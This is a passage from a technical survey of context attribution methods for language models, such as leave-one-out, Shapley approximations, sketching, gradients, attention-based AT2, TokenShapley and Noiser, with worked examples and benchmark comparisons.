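Write φ(w) for the log probability of the answer at the fading levels w, and eᵢ for the setting that hides only unit i. A Taylor series predicts φ(eᵢ) from derivatives at the full document:

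φ(eᵢ) = φ(0) + first-degree term + second-degree term + …

The coefficients of degree r form a table T⁽ʳ⁾ with an entry for every combination of r units. Liaw and colleagues call φ stable if, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ,

where ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and α(B) doesn't grow with the number of units. Their guarantee uses B = 4, so the limit on the terms falls by a factor of four with each degree. Stopping after degree N then adds an error of at most α(4)/(3 · 4ᴺ).

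The condition also limits the sum over all units. In a prompt with 10,000 units, only a few can therefore have large higher-degree terms, which brings back a kind of sparsity.

A sentence that decides the answer can easily violate the condition. Suppose fading it out moves the logit of the answer linearly from 5 to −5. The log probability falls by 5 in total, but its slope at the full document is only 0.07, because the answer is almost certain there. This function's Taylor series converges only up to w ≈ 0.59, so adding more terms doesn't help at w = 1.

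### Differentiating forward through a backward pass

Backward differentiation, the method that trains neural networks, gives the slopes for all d units in one pass. It has no equally cheap version for second and higher derivatives, since there are d² second derivatives alone. Forward differentiation gives derivatives of any degree, but only along one chosen direction. Liaw and colleagues combine them by applying forward differentiation to the backward pass itself:

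1. Run a backward pass to get the first-degree term of every unit exactly.
2. Draw a random direction g, with one complex number per unit, and compute how the whole list of slopes changes along it. This computation is one sketch.
3. Turn the result for each unit into an estimate of its higher-degree terms. Repeat with new directions, discard the most extreme estimates and average the rest.
4. Use the same sketches to estimate how uncertain each unit's score is. Remove the most uncertain units one at a time and use their exact values.

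Let A be the table of second-degree coefficients. The sketch gives Σⱼ Aᵢⱼgⱼ for unit i. Multiplying this by the complex conjugate of gᵢ gives Aᵢᵢ on average, because the products of different units' random numbers average to zero. Leave-one-out needs only Aᵢᵢ from this table, and the entries for pairs add only noise.

In the bridge document, suppose that fading a sentence reduced its contribution in proportion. Then

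φ = 8 − w₁ − 3w₃ − 3w₄ − 4w₂w₅ + 3w₃w₄,

up to a constant. The slopes alone already give the leave-one-out scores (1, 0, 3, 3, 0), so the higher-degree terms should come out as zero. A single sketch would nevertheless add a typical error of 1.4 to the score of sentence 2, because of its interaction with sentence 5. Averaging eight sketches reduces this to 0.5. Interactions, which SPEX sets out to find, are a nuisance here. Even with no error, the result is a leave-one-out score, so sentences 2 and 5 still get zero.

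### The number of sketches

The exact removals in step 4 keep the count low. Stability limits the sum of the squared uncertainties, so at most about 1/ε units can have a squared uncertainty above ε. The program measures those exactly. Every other unit has an uncertainty of at most √ε, and averaging about 1/ε sketches brings that down to about ε. With more careful accounting, Liaw and colleagues prove that all d scores have an error of order ε, with a fixed probability such as 99%, after a number of evaluations of order

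min( d, √log(1/ε) / ε ).

Once the prompt is long enough, the count no longer depends on its length. Forward differentiation alone would need about log(d)/ε² evaluations.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if it uses only the model's values, slopes and changes of slopes along chosen directions. The proof uses functions with only second-degree terms, so the scores are the diagonal entries of the matrix A. Each evaluation gives little more than the product of A with two vectors. If A is random and the algorithm has obtained at most d/8 such products, at least half of the diagonal entries still contain an unknown random part, and some estimate will probably be off by about √log(d)/d. An algorithm that inspects the network's computation directly might do better.

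The constants are large. With ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in the proof require about 89,000 sketches and 2,900 exact removals. Plain leave-one-out uses fewer queries for any prompt with fewer than about 92,000 units, and each sketch takes more computation than an ordinary run. These numbers are probably much higher than necessary, but nobody has yet shown how few sketches a long prompt needs.

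Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one prompt of 12 text chunks, of which only chunk 7 contained the answer to the question. They ranked the chunks by slope, measured chunk 7 exactly and sketched the other 11 with chunk 7 kept in the prompt. In 128 trials of eight sketches each, the combined sketches varied less than forward-only sketches with the same budget. The estimated size of the Taylor coefficients fell over the four degrees they showed.

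They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that 12 direct removals may be faster. They measured the decay with chunk 7 held in place, and the remaining chunks were irrelevant to the question. The experiment doesn't test the harder case, where two chunks both state the answer. That would be a better test because both chunks could have small slopes, and the ranking might not pick out either.

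### Gradients: all units from one backward pass

Gradient attribution keeps only the first-degree information. It runs the model once on the document and answer, then runs one backward pass, which takes about twice the computation of the forward run. The total is about the computation of three forward runs, regardless of the number of units. The method also needs memory to store the intermediate results. Scoring another statement in the answer takes another backward pass.

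The usual score is the size of the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent a unit's tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the absolute values, and *AttriBoT* takes the square root of the sum of squares. Neither score can be negative, so neither distinguishes a unit that makes the answer less likely from one that supports it. Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the sign, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it less effective.

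A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can misjudge the effect of removing a whole sentence. Ranking by slope would place the sentence with a slope of 0.07 and a removal effect of 5 below an unimportant sentence with a slope of 0.1. This could partly explain the weak results for gradients in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Attention scores and AT2

Attention weights take even less extra computation, because the model already computes them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged them over all heads and layers. The average came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A plain average counts all heads equally, even though they have different functions.

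AT2 (Attribution with Attention) learns how much weight to give each attention head so that the weighted attention predicts the effects of removing parts of example documents. After training, it can score a new document without removing anything. The training itself requires queries, so AT2 is most useful for explaining many answers from the same model. A different model needs new head weights, and scores may be less reliable for documents unlike the training examples. AT2 also needs the attention weights from every head, which commercial services don't usually provide.

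### TokenShapley: exact scores for a different predictor

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for every token in a document without removing anything from the language model's input. It replaces the language model with a simple nearest-neighbour predictor. The method stores each document token with a hidden state, the vector a model computes from the words before it. To explain a token of the answer, it takes the hidden state just before that token and finds the K most similar stored ones. These neighbours vote for the tokens stored with them, and closer neighbours have more weight. The value function is 1 if the vote produces the answer's token and 0 otherwise.

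For this predictor, an existing algorithm finds all the Shapley values in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens. It counts the sets in which a token would change the vote, without going through all 2ᵈ sets. The language model processes the document and the answer only once. Xiao and colleagues report 11% to 23% better accuracy than earlier methods on two datasets that test attribution for single words.

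However, these scores are exact for the vote, not for the language model. A stored token can have a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. For "1932" in the bridge example, the copies in sentences 2 and 5 can have positive scores, which is better than the zeros from leave-one-out. "1929" and "three" can't, although the model combines them to reach the date.

"1929" can even get a negative score. Suppose K = 1 and the stored tokens, from nearest to farthest, are "1932" from sentence 2, "1929" from sentence 3 and "1932" from sentence 5. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The value for "1929" is negative because, when sentence 2 is absent, "1929" is nearer than the "1932" in sentence 5 and is used instead. The method is therefore best suited to finding where a name or number appears in the document, and is of little use for explaining conclusions the model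 worked out.

### What works through a text-only interface

A user who can only send text and read text needs a method that accepts any number as the value of a query:

| Method | Model runs for 100 units | What it reads from the model | Text only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Probability of the original answer | Yes, with answer similarity instead |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | One number per query | Yes, with answer similarity |
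| SPEX | About 25,500 | One number per query | Yes, with answer similarity |
| Sketching | 100, as direct removal is cheaper | Derivatives and adjustable attention | No |
| Gradients | One forward and one backward | Derivatives | No |
| AT2 | One, after training | Attention weights | No |
| TokenShapley | One | Hidden states | Only with another model's hidden states |

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. To use a method that needs a model's internals, a user can run an open model on the same document and answer, as *AttriBoT* does with its proxies, but the scores then describe the open model.

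Switching ContextCite from log probabilities to text similarity also loses information, which the query count doesn't reflect. Only three of the 32 versions of the bridge document give "1932" a probability above one half. In most of the others, the model would probably write something else, and the comparison would miss whether it had nearly written "1932" or was nowhere close to doing so. With log probabilities, all of those versions help determine the scores. A user who has access only to the output text may do better to drop fewer sentences per query, although redundant sentences would then be dropped together less often.

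## How the methods compare in tests

Exact Shapley values take too many queries to compute for a long document, so most tests instead remove the units that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes from the original answer. If the method has found the text that the model relied on, removing a few units should change the output a lot.

A perturbation curve plots this change against the share of text removed. The area under the perturbation curve (AUPC) summarizes it in one number, and higher is better. The curve depends only on how a method ranks the units, so doubling every score doesn't change it.

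### MExGen's eight comparisons

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used AUPC to compare PartitionSHAP with three methods in their MExGen framework: leave-one-out (LOO), C-LIME and L-SHAP. Language models summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM) and answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. The summaries came from DistilBART (306 million parameters, 1,000 articles per dataset), Flan-UL2 (20 billion, 500 articles) and Llama 3 8B (500 articles). The answers came from Flan-T5-Large (770 million) and Llama 3 8B.

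Because the units differ in length, the researchers ranked them by score per token and removed them in that order until at least 20% of the tokens were gone. For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, they measured the drop in the log probability of the original answer. The other two models ran behind a service that returned only text, so the researchers used SUMM, a scalarizer based on the SHAP library. It measures the probability that a small summarisation model assigns to the original answer when given the new one.

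PartitionSHAP got as many queries as the more expensive of C-LIME and L-SHAP, while LOO made only its usual one per unit. These are the areas:

| Dataset | Model | LOO | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
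| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM | Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP came last in seven of the eight rows. This may be partly because it scores spans of tokens rather than sentences and phrases. For DistilBART on XSUM, the researchers also ran Captum's version of LIME with the same units and number of queries as C-LIME, and C-LIME's curve was clearly higher. That result supports removing only a little text at a time, at least in a test that removes only a fifth of the text.

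### One query per unit against ten

LOO did almost as well as methods that used several times as many queries. With DistilBART, C-LIME used ten queries per unit and L-SHAP about nine. On XSUM, their areas were 13.6 and 13.8, compared with 13.1 for LOO. The largest gain in the table is L-SHAP's 11% over LOO for DistilBART on CNN/DM. On average, LOO reached 96% of the area of the better of the other two methods. C-LIME and L-SHAP each beat the other in four rows.

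The results are close partly because all three versions share the same LOO scores for sentences with Flan-UL2 and Llama 3. In those five rows, the better of C-LIME and L-SHAP beat LOO by an average of 2%. In the other three rows, where each algorithm scored the sentences itself, the average was 7%. The small models also had larger query budgets, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered more.

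The areas have no standard errors, and a gap such as 22.4 against 22.1 could easily be noise. LOO looks like the sensible default on these datasets for someone paying per query, but this test may not detect the mistakes that LOO is known to make.

### Testing the test on five sentences

For the bridge document, the LOO scores are (1, 0, 3, 3, 0) and the Shapley values are (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2). LOO therefore removes the sentences in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, while the Shapley order is 2, 5, 3, 4, 1. The full document has a value of 8, and each removal lowers it as follows:

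| Sentences removed | Drop, LOO order | Running sum | Drop, Shapley order | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 | 8 | 26 |

LOO leads the Shapley order by 6 to 4 if the test stops after two removals, but the Shapley order leads by 11 to 10 if it stops after three. The result also depends on how the test adds up the scores. If it joined the points with straight lines and measured the area under them, LOO would stay ahead until the fourth removal.

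C-LIME with K = 2 and L-SHAP with a radius of 1 rank the five sentences in the same order as LOO, so all three get the same curve. However, L-SHAP gives sentences 3 and 4 their correct score of 1.5, while LOO gives them 3. Methods with nearly equal AUPC can therefore produce very different scores. They can also share an error, as these three do in giving sentences 2 and 5 too little credit.

With a 20% cut-off, which method wins can depend on the document's length. In a document of five sentences of equal length, the test removes one sentence, and LOO beats Shapley 3 to 0. If the same five sentences appear in a document with 95 others that have no effect, the test removes 20. The Shapley order removes both statements of the answer in its first two steps, and its drops sum to 146. LOO scores those two statements at zero, tied with the 95 other sentences, so its drops sum to about 79 on average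 when ties are broken at random.

Dividing scores by length, as MExGen does, can also change the result. Dividing the Shapley scores by word count changes the order to 2, 3, 5, 4, 1. This order separates the two redundant sentences and gives drops of 0, 3, 7, 7 and 8.

None of these methods would produce the order with the highest total. Removing the sentences in that order, 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, gives drops of 3, 3, 7, 8 and 8, which sum to 29. Sentences 3 and 4 have identical roles, but sentence 3 comes first and sentence 4 last because sentence 4 is useless once sentence 3 is gone. The best order for a perturbation curve is therefore the one that maximizes total damage to the answer across the removals, and it may not correspond to any fair set of scores.

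Some researchers also test sufficiency by keeping only the top-ranked units. They call the drop after removing those units comprehensiveness. Sentence 3, which LOO ranks joint first, has a value of 0 on its own, while sentence 2 has a value of 4. LOO does better on comprehensiveness when one sentence is removed, but does worse on sufficiency.

Repeated facts may also explain the one row that PartitionSHAP won, though the paper doesn't show that they do. With Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, MExGen's curves were higher for the first 5% of tokens, but PartitionSHAP's was higher later. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP finds larger changes later because it tests larger removals. The Shapley order for the bridge document also starts slowly and then overtakes LOO.

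### Asking the model for its own ranking

Another option, which takes much less computation, is to ask the model which parts of the text it used. In a second experiment on XSUM and CNN/DM, Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units and asked DeepSeek-V3 and Granite-3.3-8B to list the most important 30%, in order. The models only had to give unit numbers, which is easier than assigning scores.

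| Dataset | Model | Output measure | C-LIME | LOO | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/DM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

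DeepSeek-V3's own ranking tied with LOO on CNN/DM and took only one extra call, but it was behind LOO for the first few removals, which matter most to a reader. The comparison used ordinary news summaries, where the important sentences are often easy to guess. In Wang and colleagues' tests with planted text, the sources the model listed when asked left out many of the passages that had caused a wrong answer.

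### Different scalarizers, different rankings

Changing the scalarizer can reorder the units considerably. For DistilBART on XSUM, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran C-LIME with six scalarizers and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings from SUMM and BARTScore agreed closely (0.95), as did those from BERTScore and embedding similarity (0.91). The log probability ranking correlated less with those from the five text-based measures (0.43 to 0.58).

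Explanations generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the explanation, so researchers can favour their own method just by choosing which scalarizer the test uses. Explanations based on log probability did well whichever scalarizer the test used, and the researchers recommend log probability when it is available. BERTScore came closest to it among the text-based options. With BERTScore, C-LIME still beat PartitionSHAP in tests that measured log probability, both on XSUM with DistilBART and on SQuAD with Flan-T5-Large.

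### What 88 practitioners preferred

The survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners from one large technology company gave a different ranking. Participants saw news articles and DistilBART's summaries, drawn from a set of ten, with colours marking the influence of each part. They compared pairs of explanations and chose which better explained how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

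Survey participants rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP on both questions (p = 0.011 and p = 0.007), although the two methods had nearly equal areas on this dataset (13.6 and 13.8). PartitionSHAP had an area of only 9.4, yet the survey found no significant difference between it and C-LIME. When comparing scalarizers, 57% of participants thought BERTScore explained the summary better, and 35% chose log probability.

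These answers reflect how convincing an explanation looks. The participants couldn't remove a sentence and watch the summary change, so they had to judge whether the coloured text seemed a likely source. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures perception and not necessarily fidelity. The survey also left out LOO, so it doesn't show whether users would notice the difference between LOO and the methods that need more computation.

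### Doubling the queries for reasoning steps

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* directly tests what extra queries add. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each sentence of the question and each step of the model's reasoning, one at a time, and measures the log probability of every later step. The same runs can score all the steps, so for a question of five sentences and an output of 100 steps, 105 runs give 5,450 scores, one for each earlier unit's effect on each later step.

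The variant with twice the budget also removes one random pair of units for every single removal. The tests used Qwen3-8B and three models that DeepSeek had trained from Llama and Qwen models. On GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, the areas were:

| Model | Single removals | Single removals and pairs | Thought Anchors | Best ranking from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 231.0 | 232.4 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
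| DeepSeek's Qwen 14B | 216.7 | 218.6 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen3 8B | 138.6 | 139.7 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 168.0 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

Across four models and five datasets, doubling the queries raised the area in 18 of 20 cases, but never by much more than 1%. The small gain doesn't show that interactions between steps are rare, because so few random pairs will usually miss any particular redundant pair. Using the extra queries for larger removals might have helped more.

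Thought Anchors needs about as many runs as single removals do, but it measures how the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift. AttriCoT's areas on GSM8K were 3% to 19% higher, probably in part because the perturbation curves measure log probability, which AttriCoT also uses for its scores. The prompted rankings did much worse, even when GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model, provided them.

Dennis Wei was a lead author of both this study and MExGen, and the two use nearly the same kind of test. LOO does well in both, so this is weaker evidence for LOO than the same result from independent groups would be.

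### Noise instead of removal

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, avoid unnatural gaps by keeping every token in the text. They add random noise to one token's embedding, the vector through which the token enters the model. The method has three steps:

1. For each token, use a binary search to find the strongest noise that leaves the model's most likely next token unchanged.
2. Take the lowest of these limits, so that the same strength is safe for every token.
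3. Add noise of that strength to one token at a time and score the token by the drop in the answer's probability.

With ten noise vectors and ten search steps, Noiser takes at least 20 runs per token, or about 110 if every vector needs its own search. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of tokens but is well above that of LOO, and the user needs access to the embeddings. Noiser also tests one token at a time, so a second copy of a fact can still hide the effect of the first.

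Noiser had the highest average faithfulness on three text-completion tasks and six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its averages were 1.81, 5.07 and 5.58, against 0.46, 3.01 and 3.67 for LOO, which the paper calls occlusion. These numbers are logarithms of how much better a method did than random scores.

However, the faithfulness measure may favour Noiser. It blanks out random parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's score, which is more like adding noise to an embedding than deleting a word. The results for one task also seem to contain a copying error, because eight of the nine older methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for two Gemma models of different sizes.

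A second test gave Llama 3.3 70B only the top-ranked half of the words and asked it to complete the sentence. It gave the right word 51% of the time with LOO's selection, 45% with Noiser's and 39% with LIME's. But the larger model may know the answer from a single name, so the test partly measures whether the selected words are informative to another model.

### Comparisons from 2026

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares four published methods on the same questions. On HotpotQA, removing the single highest-ranked unit caused these drops in log probability, on the paper's scale:

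| Model | ContextCite | AttriBoT | TracLLM | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7 | 23.3 | 22.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 92.2 | 88.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.5 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 1.2 |

No method can beat exact LOO on this test if the units and the output measure are the same, because exact LOO's top score is by definition the largest drop from one removal. AttriBoT approximates LOO, so its result with Llama 3 must come from errors in the approximation or from differences in how the methods were set up. ContextCite fits its scores to random removals, and it came first in all nine combinations of model and dataset when methods had to predict the effects of random removals. The paper concludes that such tests tend to favour the methods most similar to the test itself.

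It therefore adds a test based on correct answers, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. The test measures how much of the accuracy gained from the passages remains when the model gets only the top-ranked ones, and how much is lost when those are removed. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine settings. With Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone produced the whole gain, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it. The other passages could evidently replace much of the information in the top three, as sentence 5 can replace sentence 2.

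Studies also disagree about whether LIME is better than LOO. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP beat LOO on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, however, found LOO more faithful than LIME on average in all three tasks. The 2026 comparison used 100 examples and one model with 0.8 billion parameters. LOO made only one query per word, while the other methods queried many combinations of words. Replacing words with a mask instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.66 to 0.58 on one task but didn't change the methods' ranking.

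When a model reasons before answering, the prompt also affects the answer through the intermediate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* counts this indirect influence as well as the direct effect. On two question-answering datasets, this improved on the direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. All 40 used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

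*RoPE-LIME* (2026) compares scores with human labels instead. The labels are the five most influential words in each of 50 exam questions, chosen by hand. RoPE-LIME's scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model matched these labels better than scores from gSMILE, an earlier method using GPT-4o mini, but the paper describes RoPE-LIME's absolute performance as modest. Like the survey, this test measures whether an explanation agrees with people's expectations, but a model may have used other words.

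### Models, lengths and budgets

Most of the tests use open models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters, including DistilBART, Flan-T5, Llama 3 8B and several versions of Qwen. The larger models tested include Llama 3.1 70B in *AttriBoT* and DeepSeek-V3 in the work on MExGen. *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to answer yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, with LIME on the full document as a baseline. None of these studies tests a flagship model released in 2026.

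Newer models could change the results in either direction. If a model has learned more facts in training, its output may depend less on any one sentence, which would make removing one sentence at a time less informative. Large removals would be more trustworthy with a model that is more robust to missing text.

Most of the documents are also short. SQuAD uses single paragraphs, and the news articles have a few dozen sentences. Redundancy is a bigger problem in a contract or a long collection of search results. No study here compares LOO, L-SHAP, C-LIME, random orderings and ContextCite on the same long documents with the same number of queries. A fair comparison would plot accuracy against the number of queries, test both removing and keeping the top units, and include documents with deliberately repeated facts.

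### The methods side by side

In this table, d is the number of units and m is the number of random orderings. "Output" means either the log probability of the original answer or a similarity score computed from text.

| Method | Queries | Access needed | Interactions seen | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | Output | None directly; jointly necessary units each get full credit | Redundant units score zero |
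| L-SHAP, radius 1 | 4d − 4 | Output | Between adjacent units | Misses copies elsewhere in the document |
| C-LIME, K = 2 or 3 | 5d to 10d | Output | Random small groups, with little weight | Close to leave-one-out in long documents |
| Random orderings with reversals | At most 2 + m(d − 1) | Output | Pairs exactly, larger groups with noise | Uses heavily cut documents |
| Leverage SHAP | About d · log d for a fixed error, with a large constant | Output | Pairs exactly, larger groups with noise | Uses heavily cut documents |
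| PartitionSHAP | 500 by default | Output | Between neighbouring spans and their surroundings | Spreads credit evenly over unsplit spans |
| TracLLM | About 1,050 for 200 passages | Output | Between groups of passages | May discard an important group early |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Output | Averaged into single scores | Many copies or many relevant units |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times d · log₂ d | Output | Finds and names a few large ones | Misses groups whose parts have no separate effect |
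| Sketching by Liaw and colleagues | Independent of d in theory for long inputs | Derivatives and adjustable attention | None, as it estimates leave-one-out | Redundant units score zero; large constants |
| Noiser | At least 20 per token | Embeddings and probabilities | None | A second copy can hide the first |
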